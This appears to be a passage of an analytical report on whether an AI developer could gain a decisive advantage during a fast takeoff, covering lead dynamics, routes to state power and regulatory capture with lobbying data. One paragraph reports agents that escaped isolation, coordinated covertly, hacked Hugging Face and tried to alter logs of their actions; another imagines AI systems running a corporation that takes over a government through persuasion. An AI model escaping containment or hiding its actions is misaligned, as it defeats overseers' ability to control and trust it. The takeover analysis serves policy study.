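Grace's summary includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's small size. The group can usually earn more by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it to itself, so others soon benefit from it too. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone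 else.

A reader objected that a project would only have to beat the world's armies, not outproduce the world. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But his billion-dollar figure is now far too low for a frontier developer. A company spending a hundred billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match what he had in mind.

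Christiano also allowed for an exception. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, partly because other people would see the change coming and bid up the price of those resources beforehand. The money now going into chips suggests that investors have seen it coming, although they could still be underestimating it.

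### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *Takeoff Forecast*, argued that a decisive advantage was possible even in a takeoff that took years. He reasoned that since the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so some company or country might well have one when the takeoff started, and might keep it.

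Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

If most of the leader's progress comes from research that everyone can read, the leader and its competitors speed up equally. The gap between them grows only slightly, and a competitor needs less and less time to cover it. For example, a competitor working at ten times the old pace would need only about nine days to make up a lead that would have taken three months at the old pace.

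Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. He recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the year's best posts.

Part of the argument may still hold. One reader asked whether the ability to win depends on being ahead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model based on that idea would probably be better than his own. If the reader is right, the comparison to two cars is less reassuring, because the distance between the cars keeps growing.

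How far the lead grows depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He offers no calculation for the 30%, but a takeoff could raise a company's share of the research, since the AI systems doing it would build mostly on results that the company had never published.

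Leaks and spying would reduce the leader's advantage. They depend on people changing jobs, talking to friends or taking bribes, and AI may not speed these up as much as it speeds up research. Kokotajlo accepts that this difference makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he isn't sure it outweighs the effect he had missed.

Christiano points out that hoarding also costs money. A developer that sells nothing can buy fewer chips than one that sells its best work. But a developer can let customers use a model over the internet without showing them how it works, while keeping a better one for its own research. It would then earn money without giving away all of its lead.

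### What a three-month lead is worth

The pace curve suggests how quickly the gap between two such companies could grow. Suppose both follow the slower curve, on which the formula gives an infinite pace at T = 20 months, one starts L months after the other, and neither learns anything from the other. Once both have started, the gap t months after the first company's start is T ln(1 + L/(T − t)) months of progress at the old pace.

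With a constant lead of three months, the leader has made 1.5 years' worth of progress after one year and its competitor has made 1.0, a gap of about half a year. After 18 months the totals are 3.8 and 2.3 years, a gap of about a year and a half. The table also shows leads of one month and one year.

| Lead in calendar time | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 months of progress | 8.1 months |
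| 3 months | 6.4 months | 18.3 months |
| 12 months | 18.3 months | 38.9 months |

If the competitor steals or copies enough of the leader's work in month 12 to be only one month behind, the gap drops from 6.4 months of progress to 2.4. If the competitor then stays one month behind, the gap grows to 8.1 by month 18, less than half of what it would have been without the theft. If both companies then continued at ten times the old pace, the gap would settle at 10 months of progress with a one-month lead and 30 with a three-month lead.

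If a general rule stopped both companies on the day the leader fully automated its research, the leader would be three months ahead. Delaying the rule by a year would increase that lead to only 6.4 months by the same measure, even though the leader would make 18 months' worth of extra progress. Another six months' delay would add twelve more months to the lead, so a company that wanted a lead would care most about delaying the rule late in the takeoff.

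The delay is worth more if only one company gets it. If the competitor couldn't automate its research during that year but kept working at the old pace, it would end the year 9.3 months of progress behind. If it had to stop improving its models altogether, it would be more than 21 months behind.

What the rule does also matters. A rule that stopped everyone's research at once would preserve whatever gap existed that day, but one that only limited model capabilities would let slower companies reach the limit while the leader waited.

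None of these gaps is obviously decisive. The 18.3-month gap in the table is about 40% of the time between the releases of GPT-2 (February 2019) and ChatGPT (November 2022). A gap that long would be a big advantage in a market for AI models. But the curve measures the quality of AI software, whereas Kokotajlo's 30 years referred to technology in general, including weapons.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

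The best public estimate is for open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put them four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate as a reason for hope, since capabilities that spread quickly could help preserve checks on power. On the slower curve, a constant four-month lead would equal eight months of progress after one year and 22 months of progress after 18 months.

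The strongest competitor with a closed model is presumably less than four months behind the leader. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI's first partners had GPT-5.6 within about a month. A company that began a takeoff with a full year's lead would therefore be in a very unusual position.

Gaps between model releases may be a poor guide to a takeoff, however, because they don't show when companies finished the models. A developer could use a model internally for months while competitors still thought they were level with it. It could also stop releasing its best models, leaving competitors unable to test or imitate them.

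The leader could also lose its lead. The example puts both companies on the same curve, but a competitor with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments. If it started three months late and its research accelerated a third faster (a T of 15 months instead of 20), it would overtake the leader after about 16 and a half months. Both companies would then be doing research at more than five times the old pace, and the original leader might not know it had fallen behind.

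### From better models to power over a state

A company with much better models than its competitors would still have to turn them into power over governments. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares a country's lead of one to three years on superintelligence to the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Although the coalition already had the tanks and aircraft, it took more than five months to move its forces into position before attacking.

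A company that designed a better weapon would still need factories, materials, energy and people to build it, and most of these don't get faster when software does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. An 18-month lead in AI software could therefore mean a much shorter lead in weapons.

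The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because the lead was long and the weapon was so destructive. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later with help from spies. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that made the bomb's fuel, and the United States had few bombs for some time after its first test.

Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether this monopoly was a decisive advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking early. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace pointed out that even if the whole country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found it hard. A company planning to overpower its own government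 would be in that small group's position, but would not have nuclear weapons.

A developer with a year's lead would also depend on things the government can reach. A frontier developer's models run in large data centers that draw power from the grid, and its executives live at known addresses. Officials could order a utility to disconnect a data center or send police to occupy it, even if a judge later ruled that they had no right to. Christiano thinks a company that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

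Bostrom likewise expects that governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor or take control of the projects. He adds that authorities may not notice in time, and that a small project designed to be secret would be hard to trace. Today's developers need too many chips to hide their data centers, but they can much more easily hide what runs inside them. A government able to stop a takeoff might therefore not know that one was happening.

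Taking over a company also wouldn't necessarily make its models harmless, because the company's lead could become decisive in the hands of the government that seized it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano has said it wouldn't be "crazy" for a major power to pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

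Very capable AI doesn't always give its owner power. Grace notes that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organizations, each with its own aims. AI could then do most of the world's work without any one person or company in charge.

### Whether cyberattacks or persuasion could be enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons among the ways AI could bring military dominance. Drones take time to manufacture, but cyber weapons are software, which a developer could in principle build in its own data centers and use the same day. Slow manufacturing therefore wouldn't protect a government from them.

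AI systems can already do real damage this way. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

Disabling a state is much harder than breaking into one company. Armed forces can keep important systems off the internet and use radios and paper if other systems fail. Defenders can use AI too, so attack and defense might speed up together, although Chan and colleagues note that human procedures could slow the defenders. The attacker's advantage would be largest if the government had only older models. If officials had early access to the developer's best models, as Anthropic promised them in June, they could look for weaknesses before anyone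 attacked.

Even a successful attack that shut down a country's banks and power stations would not give the attacker control of its army, and soldiers could still enter the attacker's data centers. To govern, a developer would need millions of people to obey it or machines that could replace them. Chan and colleagues think replacing people could become easier over time, because automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. But governments would have to install those systems first, and a year is a short time to replace police forces and armies.

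Persuasion might avoid this problem because the state would keep its own soldiers and officials. Kokotajlo says he imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism improved by technology, plus "maybe some skullduggery", and never imagined it fighting a war against the government. In his usual version, AI systems have already taken over the corporation.

Small groups have taken over large states before. In Grace's reading group, one member cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards relied on hostages, unplanned epidemics and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could use allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between human factions.

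The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that a small force can win without being stronger than all its opponents combined if it can turn them against each other. They are weaker evidence about a company that a government already regulates. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of Europeans, while American officials have dealt with powerful companies for more than a century and often distrust them. Competitors whose AI models are perhaps only a few months behind would also be lobbying the same officials.

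Even a very persuasive developer would have to wait for some decisions. Voters elect a new House only every two years, and a law has to pass both chambers. Persuading a few senior officials not to intervene would be much quicker. That might be enough to protect the developer's lead for a while, but only if those officials stayed in office and nobody else, such as a state governor or a foreign government, decided to act.

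## How timing changes the value of influencing lawmakers, regulators and courts

A developer that wanted officials to leave it alone would have to decide whom to influence and how early to start. Winning over an agency could take years, so in a short takeoff the developer might do better to stop one bill or stay on good terms with whoever can sign an emergency order.

### A formula for the value of capture

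A simple formula for the strategic value of capture is V = Δp × W − C − B. Δp is how much the company's influence lowers the probability that a binding rule arrives in time, and W is the value of escaping the rule. C is the cost of the influence, and B is the expected damage from a backlash.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would become binding between 6 and 42 months after the takeoff starts, with every date in that range equally likely. Postponing the rule by a year would move the range to 18–54 months.

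| Length of takeoff | Chance the rule arrives in time | Chance after a year's postponement | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 12 months | 17% | 0% | 17 points |
| 18 months | 33% | 0% | 33 points |
| 30 months | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 48 months | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Delaying a rule changes the outcome most in takeoffs of 18 to 42 months, when the rule might otherwise take effect just in time. In a six-month takeoff, no rule would take effect in time anyway, so a company that spent money on delay would be wasting it.

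To compare postponement with other kinds of influence, suppose that escaping all constraints is worth 100 and that cost and expected backlash together come to 10. Suppose also that:

- A company needs two years to get allies into the top posts at an agency. They can then block or repeal the rule until they lose those posts.
- In a ten-year takeoff, the allies face two presidential elections, each with a 50% chance of removing them. If they go, the rule takes effect before the takeoff ends.
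- In an 18-month takeoff, there is a 40% chance that officials stop the company with an emergency order. Their favour lowers it to 10%.

| Influence | 18-month takeoff: chance of the constraint | Value | Ten-year takeoff: chance of the constraint | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's postponement | 33% falls to 0% | 23 | Stays at 100% | −10 |
| Allies running the agency | Stays at 33% | −10 | 100% falls to 75% | 15 |
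| Favour of officials with emergency powers | 40% falls to 10% | 20 | Stays at 100%, because the ordinary rule arrives anyway | −10 |

The table treats each constraint separately. If the rule and the emergency order are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops the company in 18 months is 60%. Either postponement or favour alone would lower that to 40%, and both together would lower it to 10%. A company that had stalled a bill would therefore have more reason to court the officials as well, since their favour would then lower the chance by 30 percentage points instead of 20.

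The results depend heavily on W. If the delay also frees the company's competitors, escaping the rule might be worth only 20, and postponement would be worth −3. If escaping the rule led to a decisive strategic advantage, which is doubtful, it might be worth 1,000, and postponement would be worth 323.

The formula also leaves out partial success. A company that kept its allies for four years of a ten-year takeoff and then lost them would still have profited for four years, so the ten-year values are probably too low.

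### Whom a developer would want to influence

In a slow takeoff, a company can benefit for years from a statute's wording, such as a narrow definition or a high threshold. Voters may elect a legislature that changes the wording, but that takes time. In a fast takeoff, the wording matters less than whether the bill passes, and an opponent needs only a few allies in key positions to block it.

Agencies are more complicated because a takeoff could also make them easier to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that companies are more likely to capture regulators where innovation is fast, they know much more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A takeoff would make all three conditions more extreme. Officials who depended on a developer for information might come to share its view within months, without any corruption. If the company in the example needed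 only six months to win over the agency, having allies there would be as valuable to it as the postponement.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists regulatory capture among its reasons for opposing a central AI regulator. The objection is stronger for a slow takeoff, in which a captured agency could protect large companies for many years. But an agency with emergency powers would also be worth capturing in a fast takeoff. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, a Secretary of Commerce friendly to a developer could let an order to suspend work on its model lapse after 90 days.

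Companies can't lobby judges, but they can support politicians who will appoint sympathetic ones. Federal judges serve for life, so this can help a company for decades, though rarely within 18 months. During a fast takeoff, a developer would care more about where and when it sued, and about whether the government took its side, as the Justice Department did for xAI.

The favour of executive officials is worth more when they deal with companies one at a time, because they can then stop one company and spare another. Gregory Allen, who runs a technology policy research firm, told the Financial Times that even written American AI policy tends to consist of letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply consistently to everyone. The Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος relayed his remarks in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

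### What studies of capture have found

In the economist George Stigler's classic account, companies obtain regulation that protects them, for instance by keeping new competitors out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that most of the experts they interviewed about American AI policy worried about the opposite, that companies would secure weak rules or none. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, and none were with people then working for companies that develop general-purpose models. The paper counts influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to policy against the public interest, so useful advice to officials doesn't qualify.

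Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials pay attention to, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It could be a very cheap way to gain time, because a company that kept automated research off the agenda for a year would delay every later step. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, but their answers predate the state laws on frontier models and nearly all of the industry's election spending.

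Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identified 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The narrative that regulation stifles innovation was especially common, as were violations or contentious readings of existing law.

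The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and an attempt to influence a law may fail. The researchers say they can't show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the concern that companies could overwhelm an agency with technical evidence that only they can produce. In 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses.

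Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to this kind of capture. But a citation count doesn't measure persuasion, and trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. A developer that can call the Secretary of Commerce also has less need to write a well-referenced comment. None of the three studies measured how much time companies gained, so they can't show whether influence would matter in a fast takeoff.

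### What the companies spent in 2026

Lobbying is cheap for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports third-quarter spending of $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which brings their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Meta spent more than either total in the first quarter alone, at $7.1 million, according to Fortune (2026).

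Anthropic is worth more than $900 billion. If a rule would cost it a tenth of that, spending $5.64 million to prevent the rule would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of the rule by only one in 16,000. The cost term in the formula is therefore close to zero, and a company should be restrained mainly by the risk of a backlash or doubt that lobbying will work.

The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show which policies it asked for. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying covered subjects including copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic spent more than OpenAI although it favours stricter regulation.

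The two companies' supporters also fought each other in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favors light federal regulation, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, supports stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million. Both companies say the groups are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

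### The elections as a test of influence

Leading the Future won its most prominent fight in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory provoked a backlash. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor later said he would not give again.

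By November the political climate was much worse for the industry. Democrats won both chambers, and voters sent Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, to the House. Two committees on Leading the Future's side spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

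The groups' win rates are misleading. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it supported also don't share its aims. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who publicly supported state AI regulation.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But polls before the election had suggested that voters didn't rank AI among the most important issues, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). HR NEWS also cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending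 went to contested general-election races. The results are therefore little evidence of what the money could have achieved there.

Expectations about influence can quickly prove wrong. In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to make a deal on preemption soon, partly because the industry's new political committees would weaken the advocates' position. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that the threat was overstated and that there was little evidence a similar cryptocurrency group had swung elections. Thirteen months later, Hashim's view looks more accurate.

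A fast takeoff might leave voters no time to react. Congressional elections come every 24 months, so an 18-month takeoff that began at a random time would have a 75% chance of including one, but only a 50% chance of newly elected members taking their seats within its first 12 months. An 18-month takeoff that began in January 2027 would end in July 2028, before the next congressional election. Developers would face the Congress elected in 2026 the whole time and could not help replace unfriendly members. They would also face the same president, with the same veto and emergency powers.

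### Nvidia's access to the White House

Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use, and its dealings with the Trump administration show what access can achieve. The government had stopped it from selling its most advanced chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025, and the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million (Infobae says $6 million). In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

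This is a clearer success than any of the political committees' victories, and Nvidia achieved it without a vote in Congress. Lobbying probably isn't the whole explanation, since Trump may have agreed with Huang's arguments. But by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers and none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In an 18-month takeoff, a benefit that hadn't arrived after five months might come too late.

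Access may also have affected enforcement. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the transfer.

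The political reaction became much stronger in November 2026, after the Times reported on Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. This was eleven months after the decision on the H200. On a ten-year timeline, a company would have to live with such a reaction. In a fast takeoff, most of the damage might come after the company had got what it wanted, which would make B smaller when Δp is large.

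### Developers that support regulation

Some AI developers seem willing to be regulated. Anthropic supports state AI laws and funds a group that campaigns for stricter ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI also accepts regulation but wants it to come only from the federal government. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper, which suggests mandatory reports on automated research. They can't commit their companies to the proposal, but such reports would make it harder for either company to conceal a takeoff.

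These positions could be sincere. Many people at both companies think advanced AI is dangerous, and a developer may be willing to accept limits only if its competitors must too. The positions could also be self-interested. A company that already publishes its safety policies loses little when a law requires everyone to do so, and a single federal standard could replace state laws that OpenAI finds burdensome. Both motives can lead to the same policy, so public statements are weak evidence of which one matters more.

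A better test is whether a company supports a rule that would make it give up its lead, such as a limit on capabilities. Stigler's explanation, that large companies want rules to keep out small ones, doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act's main duties very well, because those duties apply only to large developers.

Opponents of regulation can also make accusations of capture. The post *reverse regulatory capture*, on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry can try to defeat a proposed rule by claiming that it would serve large companies. Wei and colleagues likewise question whether some corporate complaints about capture are sincere. A regulator that ignored every proposal a developer supported would lose some good rules, including the reporting duties it would need to detect a takeoff.

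### When the government uses the developer

The government can also influence the company. A president who controls export licenses, government contracts and emergency powers can reward a developer that cooperates and punish one that refuses. When the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused.

The White House has also pressured political donors. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic operative, someone "familiar with Trump's thinking" called the hire "a slap in the face". Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* suggests that the warning worked, because one of the group's first two advertisements praised a Republican candidate as a "Trump Conservative". This evidence is weak, since the group had always planned to support candidates from both parties.

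Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and five days later the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. It reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. An executive who owes his job to the president may find it hard to refuse him a favour, although no public evidence shows that Trump asked for one in return.

A frontier developer might give an administration private access to its best models, and the administration might leave the developer's research alone in return. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions, for example by using AI to persuade key decision-makers. The exchange would also give each side a reason to protect the other, and the officials best able to stop a fast takeoff would benefit from letting it continue. Congress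 could investigate and courts could hear a challenge, but both would first have to learn that the agreement existed.
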